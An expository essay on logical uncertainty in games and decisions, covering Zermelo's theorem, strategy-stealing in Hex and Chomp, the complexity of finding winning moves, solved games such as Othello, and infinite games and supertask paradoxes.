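# How to act when you do not know which strategy wins: logical uncertainty in games and decisions

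## Games, winning strategies and uncertainty about logic

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts or rules that a person already knows. A mathematician faces it when she cannot tell whether a conjecture is true, as does a chess player who knows the rules but cannot tell whether a sacrifice wins. The subject lies between decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other players do. Games are convenient for studying logical uncertainty because in many of them the rules alone determine who can win and how. The player has all the information needed to work out the right move, but must still choose without knowing which one it is.

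### Strategies and the value of a position

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move in every position that player could face, which is much more than the everyday word suggests. *Game Theory*, a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, compares it to the plan a programmer would have to give a computer before a chess match, with an answer for anything the opponent might do. Together, the two players' strategies determine the whole course of the game. A winning strategy wins whatever the opponent does, so the opponent's skill doesn't matter. The true value of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) if both sides play perfectly from there.

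These definitions do not guarantee that anyone has a winning strategy, or even that perfect play always leads to the same result. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin at the same time. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. Neither has a winning strategy, because whichever face a player shows, one of the opponent's choices beats it.

Chess is different because of a result known as Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The theorem applies to any two-player game of win, draw or loss that must end within some fixed number of moves, has no element of chance, and lets each player know all the moves made so far (perfect information). In every such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

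The usual proof uses backward induction, reasoning from the ends of the game towards its beginning. In a game between White and Black, the rules directly give a value to each position where play is over. When White is to move and every position White can reach in one move already has a value, there are three cases.

1. At least one of the reachable positions is a win for White. Then White can move there and follow the winning strategy from that point, so the present position is also a win for White.
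2. All of the reachable positions are wins for Black. Then Black can wait to see what White does and follow the winning strategy that fits, so the present position is a win for Black.
3. None is a win for White, but at least one is a draw. White can move to the draw and hold it. Black, whatever White chooses, will face a position that is a draw or better for Black. Each side can therefore force at least a draw.

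When Black is to move, the same argument holds with the players swapped. So once all the positions after a given position have values, that position has one too. Since the game has a maximum length, we can assign values to every position with at most one move left, then to every position with at most two, and so on back to the opening position. The opening position has only one value, because if White and Black both had winning strategies, playing those strategies against each other would produce two winners.

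In a game without draws, the third case never arises, so one of the two players must have a winning strategy and the game is determined.

In a 1912 lecture, published the next year, Zermelo asked whether the value of an arbitrary chess position could be defined mathematically, without psychological notions such as a "perfect player". Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward induction in it, although many textbooks credit him with the method. He worked with sets of possible continuations and was most interested in how many moves a forced win could take. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b*, judges his argument for the three-way result incomplete and credits the proof to the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár, who published at the end of the 1920s.

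### The game of 21

Chess is far too large for anyone to carry out the procedure in full, but we can do it for a children's game. Two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total that starts at 0, and whoever reaches 21 wins. There are no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy, and we can find out which one by working back from 21.

| Total when a player must move | Result for that player | Winning move |
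|---|---|---|
| 20 | win | add 1, reaching 21 |
| 19 | win | add 2, reaching 21 |
| 18 | loss | none |
| 17 | win | add 1, leaving 18 |
| 16 | win | add 2, leaving 18 |
| 15 | loss | none |

A player who must move at 18 can only go to 19 or 20, and the opponent can reach 21 from either. A player at 16 or 17 can therefore win by moving to 18. A player at 15 can only move to 16 or 17, so 15 is a losing position too. The losing positions continue every three steps, through 12, 9, 6 and 3 down to 0. The game starts at 0, so the first player starts in a losing position.

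The second player wins by always leaving a multiple of 3, answering a 1 with a 2 and a 2 with a 1. Each pair of moves adds 3, so the second player reaches 21 at the end of the seventh pair. The same reasoning solves all races of this kind. Dugar and Bhattacharya (2008), in *The Power of Reasoning*, used one in which players may add 1, 2 or 3 and the target is 23. A player can always choose a move that adds up to 4 with the opponent's last move, so the first player wins by starting with 3 and then leaving totals of 7, 11, 15 and 19.

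Someone who has just learned the rules of the game of 21 has all the information needed to work out how to win. The opponent's character does not matter, since the winning strategy works against every reply. Dugar and Bhattacharya chose their races for this reason. If a player misses the winning strategy, the cause must be faulty reasoning rather than a wrong guess about the opponent. Such failures are common. Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler (2010) ran the game as an experiment in *Epiphany in the Game of 21*. The blog post *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021) quotes their finding that, among people who had not first practised on a shorter version, 2 of the 20 second players made no mistake in the opening round.

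### Two kinds of not knowing

The newcomer to the game of 21 is ignorant in a different way from someone waiting for a die to land. The person waiting lacks a fact about the world, which they can learn by looking but not by thinking harder. A friend could tell the newcomer the trick, but the newcomer could also work it out from the rules alone.

*Logical Induction* (2016), a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, makes the same distinction between empirical and logical facts. Its example of a logical fact is what a known computation will output. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Under this definition, even an agent certain of a complete mathematical description of its universe could be uncertain about most of what that description implies.

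Both kinds of uncertainty come in degrees, and decision theorists measure them on one scale, as credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. For a fair die, the credence that it will land on six should be 1/6. It is less clear whether it makes sense to describe the newcomer's doubts in the same way, for example as a credence of 0.3 that leaving 15 wins, because "leaving 15 wins" is no more open to chance than "7 is a prime number".

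### Three questions about a win

A player can ask whether a game has a winning strategy, which strategy that is, and what they will get if they try to play it. People conflate these three questions in ordinary talk, and much confusion about how to act comes from answering one of them with the answer to another.

Zermelo's theorem settles existence for the game of 21 without any search, since the game is finite and has no draws. For chess it leaves open whether White has a winning strategy, Black has one, or neither does. Even a definite answer about existence may come without a strategy attached. Maschler and colleagues give a second proof of the theorem that makes this plain. Suppose that every game lasts K moves for each side, and write a₁, a₂ and so on for White's moves and b₁, b₂ and so on for Black's. That White has a winning strategy then means:

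∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … ∃a_K ∀b_K (White wins)

In words, there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White, and so on, such that White wins. If this statement is false, elementary logic turns every "there is" into "for every" and the reverse:

∀a₁ ∃b₁ ∀a₂ ∃b₂ … ∀a_K ∃b_K (White does not win)

Black can then answer every White move in a way that prevents White from winning, so Black has a strategy that secures at least a draw. Repeating this step with the players exchanged completes the proof. The proof examines no positions and can't be used to find good moves. Mathematicians have proved that the first player can win some games for which no one knows a winning strategy. Backward induction does provide a method for finding a strategy in principle, but the number of possible lines multiplies with each move. In chess, White has 20 possible opening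 moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which gives 400 lines after one move by each side.

The gap between existence and identity has an exact form. Let W(s) stand for "strategy s wins" and let K stand for "the player knows that". Then the two states are:

K ∃s W(s): the player knows that some strategy wins.

∃s K W(s): there is a particular strategy of which the player knows that it wins.

Anyone in the state on the lower line is also in the state on the upper line, but not the other way round. The strategy must also come in a form the player can follow. "Do whatever the winning strategy prescribes" identifies the right strategy, but no player can use it to choose a move.

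Credences have the same structure. A second player at the game of 21 might be sure that the trick is to leave multiples of either 3 or 4, but be unable to decide which. Her credence that some strategy wins is 1, while her credence in each of the two strategies is 0.5.

A player's own chance of winning depends on her as well as on the game. It is the credence that she, with her limits, will in fact win, and it can be tiny even in a won position. Suppose a second player faces an expert and tosses a coin for each move, except that at 19 or 20 he sees the winning move and makes it. To get there he must leave 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 in turn, because after any slip the expert will leave a multiple of 3 on every later turn. Each of these is a choice between two moves, so his chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. If he also knew that leaving 18 wins, he would need only five lucky tosses, and his chance in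 the same position would double to 1 in 32.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by the credence that it will occur. With a prize of £64 for a win and nothing for a loss, the coin-tosser's seat is worth 1/64 × £64 + 63/64 × £0 = £1. If he had used his credence that a winning strategy exists, which is 1, he would have valued the seat at £64 and been willing to pay £50 to play.

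### The omniscient player

Standard decision theory has trouble describing any of these people. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual model: the agent's credences obey the laws of probability, a utility function assigns a number to how much the agent values each outcome, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The laws of probability cause the trouble because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, a reasoner whose credences respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about a logical fact. The model therefore includes logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth.

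Such an agent cannot know that some strategy wins without knowing which one does. The rules of the game of 21 imply that leaving multiples of 3 wins for the second player, so an agent who is certain of the rules and of everything they imply is certain of that too. The model cannot represent the player who is unsure whether to leave multiples of 3 or of 4, because she has a credence of 0.5 in "leaving multiples of 4 wins", which the rules contradict.

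*Bounded Rationality* illustrates the difficulty with a bet. Someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, and you have ten seconds. You win by saying "181 and 457", which anyone can do. Simple arithmetic that you already accept implies that these are the factors, so by the standard model you should be confident of the answer and collect the money, but almost nobody would. The chapter also considers chess, where two ideal agents who cared only about the result would know the value of the opening position, so they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign before the first move. Zermelo had remarked at the end of his paper that an exact answer about the opening position would rob chess of the character of a game.

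An omniscient player in a drawn position against an ordinary human would still have to decide which drawing move the human is most likely to answer badly. The player would be uncertain about the human, in the same way one is uncertain about the roll of a die, but would have nothing left to work out about chess itself.

A defender of the standard model can reply that it specifies which act is best and leaves open how the agent finds it. *Bounded Rationality* makes this point with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's remark that fielders catch a ball without computing its trajectory, by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range. The reply works where people have such a shortcut, but they have none for factoring 82,717 in ten seconds.

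Another defence treats omniscience as an idealisation, like the absence of friction in physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes the view that theorists should first settle what an ideal agent would do and then ask real agents to come as close to it as they can. The article also reports the worry that an agent with all its information immediately available may not reason at all. A more practical objection for a player is that coming close to the ideal is not always nearly as good as reaching it, though it often is with a budget or a diet. In the game of 21, a player who leaves 17 instead of 18 misses the winning move by only one but still ends up in a losing position.

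## What theorems establish about wins nobody can play

Hex is the best-known game with a winning strategy that nobody has found, at least on boards of the usual size. The Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein introduced it in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash reinvented it a few years later.

### Stealing a strategy in Hex

Hex uses a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells with the same number of cells along each side, usually 11. One pair of opposite sides belongs to Blue and the other to Red. Blue goes first, and the players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell. Stones never move. A player wins by joining their two sides with an unbroken chain of their own stones.

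The proof that Blue can win rests on two facts. One is that Hex has no draws. On a full board, consider all the red stones connected to one red side, directly or through other red stones. If this group reaches the opposite red side, Red has a winning chain; otherwise, the blue stones along the group's border form one for Blue. The players cannot both have winning chains, because the chains would have to cross. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, note that the no-draw result is equivalent to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem, a central result of topology.

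The other fact is that an extra stone of your own never hurts you. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) explains why. If your strategy later requires a stone on the cell the extra stone occupies, you already have one there and can place your new stone anywhere. Otherwise, the extra stone makes no difference.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Hex is finite, has perfect information and has no draws, so by Zermelo's theorem either Blue or Red has a winning strategy.
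2. Suppose that Red, who moves second, has one. Call it S.
3. Blue places a first stone anywhere and then ignores it. Red's first stone is now like the opening move of a game in which Blue goes second, so Blue replies as S prescribes, with the colours exchanged.
4. If S ever prescribes the cell under the ignored stone, Blue places a stone on any other empty cell and ignores that one instead.
5. Blue is now playing a winning strategy with an extra stone on the board, so Blue wins. But Red can also win by following S. They cannot both win, so S does not exist.
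6. Since Red has no winning strategy, Blue has one.

This is called a strategy-stealing argument. Blue cannot follow steps 3 and 4, though they look like instructions, because they require stealing S, which the proof shows does not exist. The proof rules out a winning strategy for Red but does not identify Blue's winning strategy.

### Chomp

*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives a similar proof for Chomp. The board is a rectangular chocolate bar whose top right square is poisoned. On each turn, a player picks a square and eats it, along with whatever remains of the rectangle between it and the bar's bottom left corner. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

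Suppose the first player eats only the bottom left square. Either this wins or the second player has a winning reply. In any such reply, the second player eats a block that extends to the bottom left corner, so the first player could have won by eating that whole block on the first move, which leaves the same bar. The first player therefore has a winning move on every bar with more than one square.

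The proof does not show whether the nibble wins. It wins on a 2×2 bar, because it leaves two safe squares and the players take one each. On a 3×3 bar it loses. The opponent eats the rest of the lower left 2×2 block, leaving the top row and the right-hand column, and then copies in one arm whatever the first player eats from the other. The first player can win by eating the whole 2×2 block at the start. Leaving only the top row and the right-hand column works on every square bar. On bars with two rows, the first player can win by always leaving the lower row one square shorter than the upper. Nobody has found such a rule for rectangles in general.

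### Why the argument does not work for chess

Strategy-stealing works only when the first player can make a move that does no harm. A Hex player can ignore her extra stone, but a chess move changes the position and cannot be taken back. Chess players call a position *zugzwang* when the player to move would rather pass, because every legal move makes things worse. White might in principle be in zugzwang at the start, so strategy-stealing cannot rule out a winning strategy for Black. In the game of 21, the first player does lose because she has to move.

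The argument would work for chess if the rules allowed passing. Suppose Black had a winning strategy. White could pass, leaving Black to move in the mirror image of the starting position, and then win with Black's strategy. Both players cannot have winning strategies, so White could force at least a draw.

### Sylver Coinage

Backward induction would solve any board of Chomp or Hex, given enough time. John Conway's game Sylver Coinage, by contrast, has no fixed limit on its length. The players take turns naming positive whole numbers. Nobody may name a sum of numbers already named, with repeats allowed, and whoever names 1 loses. After 5 and 7, for example, nobody may name 12 (5 + 7) or 17 (5 + 5 + 7). Every game still ends eventually, which guarantees that one player has a winning strategy.

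R. L. Hutchings used a version of the Chomp argument to prove that opening with any prime from 5 upwards wins. After 5 and 7, for example, the largest number still available is 23. Naming 23 rules out no other number, and naming any other available number rules out 23 (18 does, because 18 + 5 = 23). So 23 serves the same purpose as the nibble in Chomp. Either naming it wins, or the opponent has a winning reply that the first player could have named instead. The same argument works for any reply to the prime except 1, which loses at once.

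If opening with n wins, then opening with any larger multiple of n loses, because the opponent can reply with n and the position is the same as if n were the only number named. So opening with a composite number that has a prime factor of 5 or more loses. The only other openings that might win are numbers of the form 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ, such as 16 or 18.

Only finitely many of these numbers can win, because no winner is a multiple of another. Suppose that 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ wins. Any other winner must then have fewer factors of 2 or fewer factors of 3. No two winners can have the same number of 2s, or the same number of 3s, so at most a winners have fewer 2s and at most b have fewer 3s. That makes at most a + b others.

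So some program classifies every opening correctly. It checks whether the number is a prime of at least 5 and, if not, looks it up in a finite list. But nobody knows the complete list, so nobody can write the program and know that it is correct.

### How hard it is to find a guaranteed win

Even when search is possible, it may take too long. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the program takes. Many games belong to PSPACE because a program can examine one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next.

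A problem is PSPACE-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. The standard example is deciding whether a statement of the form "there is an a₁ such that for every b₁ there is an a₂ …" is true, where each letter stands for a yes or a no. The statement that White has a winning strategy has the same form. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

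Bodwin and Grossman asked how hard it is to find a winning move when strategy-stealing guarantees that there is one. They studied two classes of games:

- In *symmetric Maker-Maker games*, which include Hex and tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming items, and the first to complete one of their winning sets wins. The two players' winning sets have the same structure.
- In *minimum poset games*, which include Chomp, players take turns removing an item together with everything ranked below it, and a player with nothing left to remove loses. One item ranks below all the others, like the bottom left square in Chomp.

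They proved that finding a winning move is PSPACE-hard in both classes, even when the Maker-Maker games have no draws. They describe the problems as PSPACE-complete, since a straightforward algorithm solves them using a polynomial amount of memory.

The proof for poset games takes any poset game P, whose winner we may not know, and adds an item m that ranks below everything else. The first player in the new game always has a winning move. Removing m alone makes the opponent move first in P, so this move wins if the second player wins P and loses otherwise. If the second player wins P, no other first move wins, because it would leave a position that the first player in P could also have left. We could therefore use any method for finding a winning move to determine who wins P, and deciding who wins an arbitrary poset game was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

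This result is about worst cases across an unlimited family of games and implies nothing about any single board. If 121 one-line programs each print a different cell of the 11×11 Hex board, at least one of them instantly prints a winning opening, but nobody knows which one.

Bodwin and Grossman point out that the result also does not show that Hex and Chomp are hard from their starting positions. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary, partly filled Hex board is PSPACE-complete, but a good player might be able to win from the empty board without ever reaching a hard position. A hard class of games can also include easy ones. In one Maker-Maker game, players claim lines between points and try to complete a fully connected group, and any first move is optimal because all first moves are equivalent by symmetry. Proving the corresponding hardness result for empty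 Hex boards would be a breakthrough in complexity theory, because there is only one such board of each size.

A small change to the rules can also remove the difficulty. *hex etc* (Hayward, 2022) lists an explicit winning strategy for Hex boards with unequal sides. The player whose sides are closer together divides the cells into pairs and answers each of the opponent's stones by playing in the other cell of the pair. This wins even if that player moves second.

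### Which games people have solved

Researchers distinguish several senses in which a game can be solved. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, gives the usual three:

- An *ultra-weak* solution establishes the result of perfect play from the starting position, possibly without a strategy.
- A *weak* solution also provides strategies that achieve this result from the start, using a reasonable amount of computation.
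- A *strong* solution establishes the result of every position that could arise.

Strategy-stealing provides only an ultra-weak solution. A weak solution must require only a reasonable amount of computation, because otherwise "search every line of play" would count as a weak solution of chess.

| Game | Result of perfect play | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Hex up to 9×9 | first player wins | every winning opening |
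| Hex 10×10 | first player wins | two winning openings, not counting rotations |
| Hex 11×11 and larger | first player wins | ultra-weak solution, no winning opening |
| Chomp, in general | first player wins | ultra-weak solution |
| Connect Four (7×6) | first player wins | strong solution |
| Checkers | draw | weak solution (2007) |
| Othello (8×8) | draw | weak solution (2023) |
| Chess | unknown | all endings with up to seven pieces |

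Hex gets much harder to solve as the board grows. The Computer Hex research group reported in 2010 that its program could solve all 7×7 openings in 10 minutes and all 8×8 openings in 30 hours, while a single 9×9 opening could take up to a month. The group finished solving the 9×9 board in April 2012 and showed in March 2013 that opening in the centre wins on 10×10. In *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, Fabiano and Hayward (2020) count four winning openings on 10×10, in two pairs related by rotation. By 2022, Hayward could list results for only four of the 50 distinct openings on that board, two wins and two losses.

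Casco and colleagues write in 2026 that explicit winning strategies are still known only for relatively small boards. They also prove that the shortest winning chain Blue can guarantee on the 5×5 board has seven stones, confirming a conjecture from 2004. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) describes explicit winning strategies on the 11×11 board for a player who may begin with two stones instead of one.

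Jonathan Schaeffer's team needed 18 years of computation to solve checkers, on as many as 200 computers at once. Othello has far more possible positions than checkers, about 10²⁸, but a weak solution does not have to examine them all, because once a program has found one reply that holds the draw, it can skip the alternatives. Takizawa reduced the problem to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and solved these with a modified version of an existing program, Edax, which examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

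Unlike the proof for Hex, this result cannot be checked by a reader in a few minutes. When Takizawa announced it, nobody had refereed or independently repeated the work. He acknowledges that hardware errors are possible but thinks it extremely unlikely that one would overturn the draw. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, Delorme (2023), who wrote Edax, reports reading the modified code and approving the changes. This review supports the method but does not replace a second run.

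Takizawa's software never loses from the starting position, but he does not guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes an intermediate standard that covers such blunders. A semi-strong solution gives the right move in every position that can arise as long as one of the two players has played perfectly. He computed one for Othello on a 6×6 board. An attempt to list every position for a strong solution ran out of storage after more than four trillion positions.

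### What the theorem is worth to a player

An existence theorem is most clearly useful for betting on the result of perfect play. If someone offers even odds on whether the first player would win at 11×11 Hex between perfect players, you should bet on the first player. If you have checked the proof, you should do so even if you must risk $99 to win $1. A bet on a draw in Othello deserves slightly less confidence, because it depends on the computation having no errors. Zermelo's theorem alone gives no reason to bet on any particular result in chess.

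A theorem can also help a player decide whether to move first. Against a perfect opponent at Hex, a player who moves second is certain to lose, while one who moves first has some chance. Bodwin and Grossman note that moving first is also better between ordinary players, because at worst the first player wastes the opening stone and is then in the second player's position with an extra stone. They add that this reasoning fails for Chomp, where a bad first bite can lose the game.

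Many Hex players use a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's position after seeing the opening stone. This reverses the theorem's result. After the opening stone, one side has a winning position, so the second player can win by choosing that side. On an 11×11 board, however, the second player may be unable to tell which side that is.

In other games, players with limited computing power should do the opposite of what the theorem suggests. Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which the first player designs a circuit that answers yes or no to each input. The second player wins by naming an input that gets a yes. If she fails, the first player can win by naming one, and if he fails too, the second player wins. With unlimited computing power, the second player always wins, because she will find such an input if there is one. But the first player can design the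 circuit so that he knows an input that gets a yes and keeps it secret. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an opponent with realistic computing power will almost certainly not find one. Someone who expects such an opponent should therefore choose to go first.

The theorem is much less useful once the game has started, because it applies only to the empty Hex board. After making an opening move, Blue can no longer infer that the position is winning, since the move may have been a mistake. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one opening to another. To estimate the chance of winning, Blue needs credences about particular moves and about Blue's own later play, which the proof does not provide.

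A player who knows only that some opening wins can sometimes find it by elimination. On a 2×2 Hex board, the only two distinct openings are a sharp corner and a blunt corner. One of them must win, so a player who sees that the sharp corner loses can choose the blunt corner without analysing it. On an 11×11 board, Blue would have to show that 60 of the 61 distinct openings lose, which is impossible if more than one wins.

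## Infinite games in which neither player, or each player, has a winning strategy

Every game discussed so far ends after finitely many moves, so one player must have a winning strategy if there are no draws. In some games where play never ends or has no first move, neither player has a winning strategy, and in others both do.

### A game with no draws and no winning strategy

Set theorists usually study infinite games in a form that David Gale and F. M. Stewart introduced in 1953. As Finkel (2013) defines it in *The Determinacy of Context-Free Games*, two players take turns writing a letter from a fixed alphabet, and each sees everything written so far. Their letters form an infinite word. Player 1 wins if the word is in a set specified by the rules, and Player 2 wins otherwise.

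Backward induction does not work in infinite games because there is no last move to reason back from. The axiom of choice implies that in some of these games, neither player has a winning strategy. This axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets, one member can be picked from each, even if no rule describes the picks.

We put two infinite sequences of 0s and 1s in the same class if they differ in only finitely many places, and use the axiom of choice to pick a representative from each class. Every sequence then differs from its representative in a finite number of places, and that number is even or odd.

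The players take turns adding any finite block of 0s and 1s to the end of a sequence. Player 1 wins if the completed sequence differs from its representative in an even number of places, and Player 2 wins if the number is odd. So changing one digit always changes the winner.

Suppose that Player 2 had a winning strategy. Someone could then play against it on two boards at once:

1. On the left board, open with 0. Call the strategy's reply A.
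2. On the right board, open with 1 followed by A. Call the reply B.
3. On the left board, play B. Call the reply C.
4. On the right board, play C, and continue in this way for ever.

The left board ends up with 0ABC… and the right board with 1ABC…. These sequences differ in one place, so they have different winners. A winning strategy for Player 2 would have won on both boards, so Player 2 has no winning strategy. The same argument works against any strategy for Player 1, except that the strategy's opening block is the same on both boards and the copying starts after it.

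This makes it hard to say what a seat in the game is worth. Let u be 1 if Player 1 wins and 0 if she loses. Whatever strategy σ she adopts, some strategy τ for Player 2 beats it, so she can guarantee only 0. But whatever strategy Player 2 adopts, some strategy for Player 1 beats it, so he cannot hold her below 1:

max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ) = 0

min_τ max_σ u(σ, τ) = 1

In a determined game these two numbers are equal, and they give how much the seat is worth to a perfect player. Matching Pennies has the same gap between them as an undetermined infinite game, but a player can close it by tossing the coin, which wins half the time whatever the opponent does.

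Tossing coins does not help in the infinite game. If the players choose every digit by coin toss, we cannot assign a probability, in the ordinary sense, to Player 1 winning. Whatever the first million digits are, each way of continuing can be paired with one that differs only in the next digit and has the opposite winner. So if Player 1 had a probability of winning, it would still be exactly 1/2 after a million digits, or after any other number. But when an event depends on a sequence of tosses and has a probability in the ordinary sense, that probability almost always approaches 0 or 1 as the results come in.

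The set of winning sequences is therefore non-measurable, which means that standard probability theory cannot assign it a probability. The theory can still bound the probability by measuring sets inside it and sets that contain it, but here the bounds are 0 and 1, which rule nothing out. It is a separate question whether this gap means that a seat in the game cannot be ranked against a fixed sum of money.

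### Which infinite games are determined

Only games with unusual winning sets behave like this. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that every Gale–Stewart game with a Borel winning set is determined. A set is Borel if we can build it from conditions on finitely many letters, such as "the third letter is 1", by repeatedly taking the complement of a set or the union of a finite or infinite list of sets. The set of all words with infinitely many 1s is Borel, as are nearly all the sets that come up in ordinary mathematics.

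Sometimes the winning strategy is easy to describe. In *Topological Games, Supertasks, and (Un)determined Experiments*, Mormann discusses a game in which Alice names a number between 0 and 1 and Bob names a larger one below 1. They then take turns naming a number strictly between the last two. Alice's numbers rise towards a limit, and she wins if the limit belongs to a target set that both players know in advance.

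If the target is the set of fractions, Bob can win. He arranges the fractions in a list t₁, t₂, t₃, …, and on his nth turn he names tₙ if that is legal, or any legal number otherwise. Alice's limit lies above all her numbers and below all of Bob's, so it cannot be a fraction. If the target is the set of irrational numbers, Alice has a winning strategy.

In 1962, Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed the axiom of determinacy, which states that every Gale–Stewart game in which the players name whole numbers is determined. It contradicts the axiom of choice, because the players in the game with blocks could number the possible blocks and name those numbers instead, and neither would have a winning strategy. Most mathematicians keep the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

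The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, do not settle whether a winning strategy exists in every game. *Infinite Games Specified by 2-Tape Automata* (Finkel, 2013) defines winning sets using machines with a finite number of internal states. For one of these machines, Player 1 has a winning strategy in one mathematical universe that satisfies ZFC, but neither player has one in another such universe. So if ZFC is consistent, its axioms can neither prove nor disprove that one of the players has a winning strategy in this game.

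A player who faces this game cannot end her uncertainty by thinking for longer, whereas an unlimited search would settle 11×11 Hex. She could adopt a stronger axiom, but that is different from working out what follows from those she already accepts. Finkel explains that games of this type are all determined if and only if a particular real number called 0♯ (zero sharp) exists, which ZFC cannot prove. Strictly speaking, her uncertainty is not logical uncertainty, because neither answer follows from what she knows. If she has a credence of 0.6 that Player 1 can force a win, that credence must partly be about which axioms are true.

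### Bacon's game

*A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Andrew Bacon, 2011) describes a game in which both players have a winning strategy. The players, Alice and Bob, complete a supertask, which is an infinite series of actions in a finite time. They play a round at 1/n hours past noon for every positive whole number n. The last round is at 1:00, and the rounds before it are at 12:30, 12:20, 12:15, 12:12 and so on. There is no first round, because infinitely many rounds come before each one.

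In each round, Alice calls heads or tails, and Bob hears her call before making his own. Alice wins the game if their calls match in all but finitely many rounds. Otherwise, Bob wins.

Bob's winning strategy is to say the opposite of whatever Alice has just said. Their calls then never match.

Alice's winning strategy uses the axiom of choice. Before noon, she sorts all possible records of Bob's calls into classes, with two records in the same class if they differ in only finitely many rounds. She picks a representative from each class. At 12:20 she has heard all of Bob's calls from 12:15 and earlier. Only three of his calls are still to come, so she knows which class his full record will belong to. She makes the call that this class's representative has for 12:20.

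She does the same in every round and always gets the same representative. Bob's record differs from this representative in only finitely many rounds, so their calls match in all the others.

Each strategy wins whatever the opponent does, but the players cannot both follow their strategies in every round. If both follow them in a given round, Alice makes the representative's call and Bob makes the opposite one, so his record differs from the representative in that round. This can happen in only finitely many rounds. In all the others, at least one player must depart from their strategy, although nothing in any single round prevents either player from following theirs.

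In chess, we can show that the players don't both have winning strategies by playing the two strategies against each other. We can't do this in Bacon's game because it has no first round. Each call depends on infinitely many earlier ones, so a pair of strategies may fit no possible course of play, or several. For example, if both players always repeat what the other said in the previous round, they might both call heads every time or both call tails every time.

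Both players can have winning strategies even without the axiom of choice. *Lion and Man* (Bollobás, Leader and Walters, 2009) studies chases in which a lion and a man have the same top speed. One chase takes place in a cylinder, where distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so each can run at full speed horizontally and vertically at once. The man starts at the centre of the floor and the lion starts directly above him.

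The lion can win by staying directly above the man while descending at full speed. The man can win by first moving out from under the lion. If the lion began by running right at full speed, for however short a time, the man runs left. Otherwise he runs right. Either way, the lion is no longer above him, and he can evade it forever using a method the mathematician Abram Besicovitch found in 1952. The two strategies cannot both be followed in the same game, because a lion that stays above a man running right must also run right, and the man's strategy would then have him run left.

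This chase has a first instant but no next one, so the same difficulty arises. Bollobás and colleagues call a strategy locally finite if, at every moment, it commits the player to a course for some further time. They prove that if one player has a locally finite winning strategy, the other has no winning strategy at all. *Lion and Man* also uses the axiom of choice to construct a race in which neither runner can force even a draw. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017) uses locally finite strategies to show that the man can escape and that the lions cannot also have a winning strategy.

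### Choosing well every time

Bacon's second puzzle needs only one player and does not use the axiom of choice. It is modelled on the philosopher Stephen Yablo's paradox about an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. The player must answer yes or no at 1/n hours past noon for every n. She earns a reward for answering yes if all her earlier answers were no, and for answering no if any earlier answer was yes.

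In any round, the player can recall her earlier answers and work out which answer earns the reward, but she cannot earn it in every round. Suppose she did. If she ever answered yes, all her earlier answers must have been no. But then the no just before that yes also followed only noes, so it earned nothing. She therefore never answered yes. But then every answer was a no that followed only noes, so she earned nothing.

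Bacon concludes that an agent may be able to respond rationally to any one choice in a series but not to all of them, even when the choices are independent. Rationality may require taking the reward in a given round, but it cannot require taking it in every round, because that is impossible.

In an earlier case, an agent can do everything that seems rational and still regret the result. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

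Satan points out that Eve should take piece 1 whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and can still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Satan's argument fails if Eve decides about all the pieces at once. She should compare whole selections, and taking every piece is worse than taking none. No selection is best, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece, but many selections are good.

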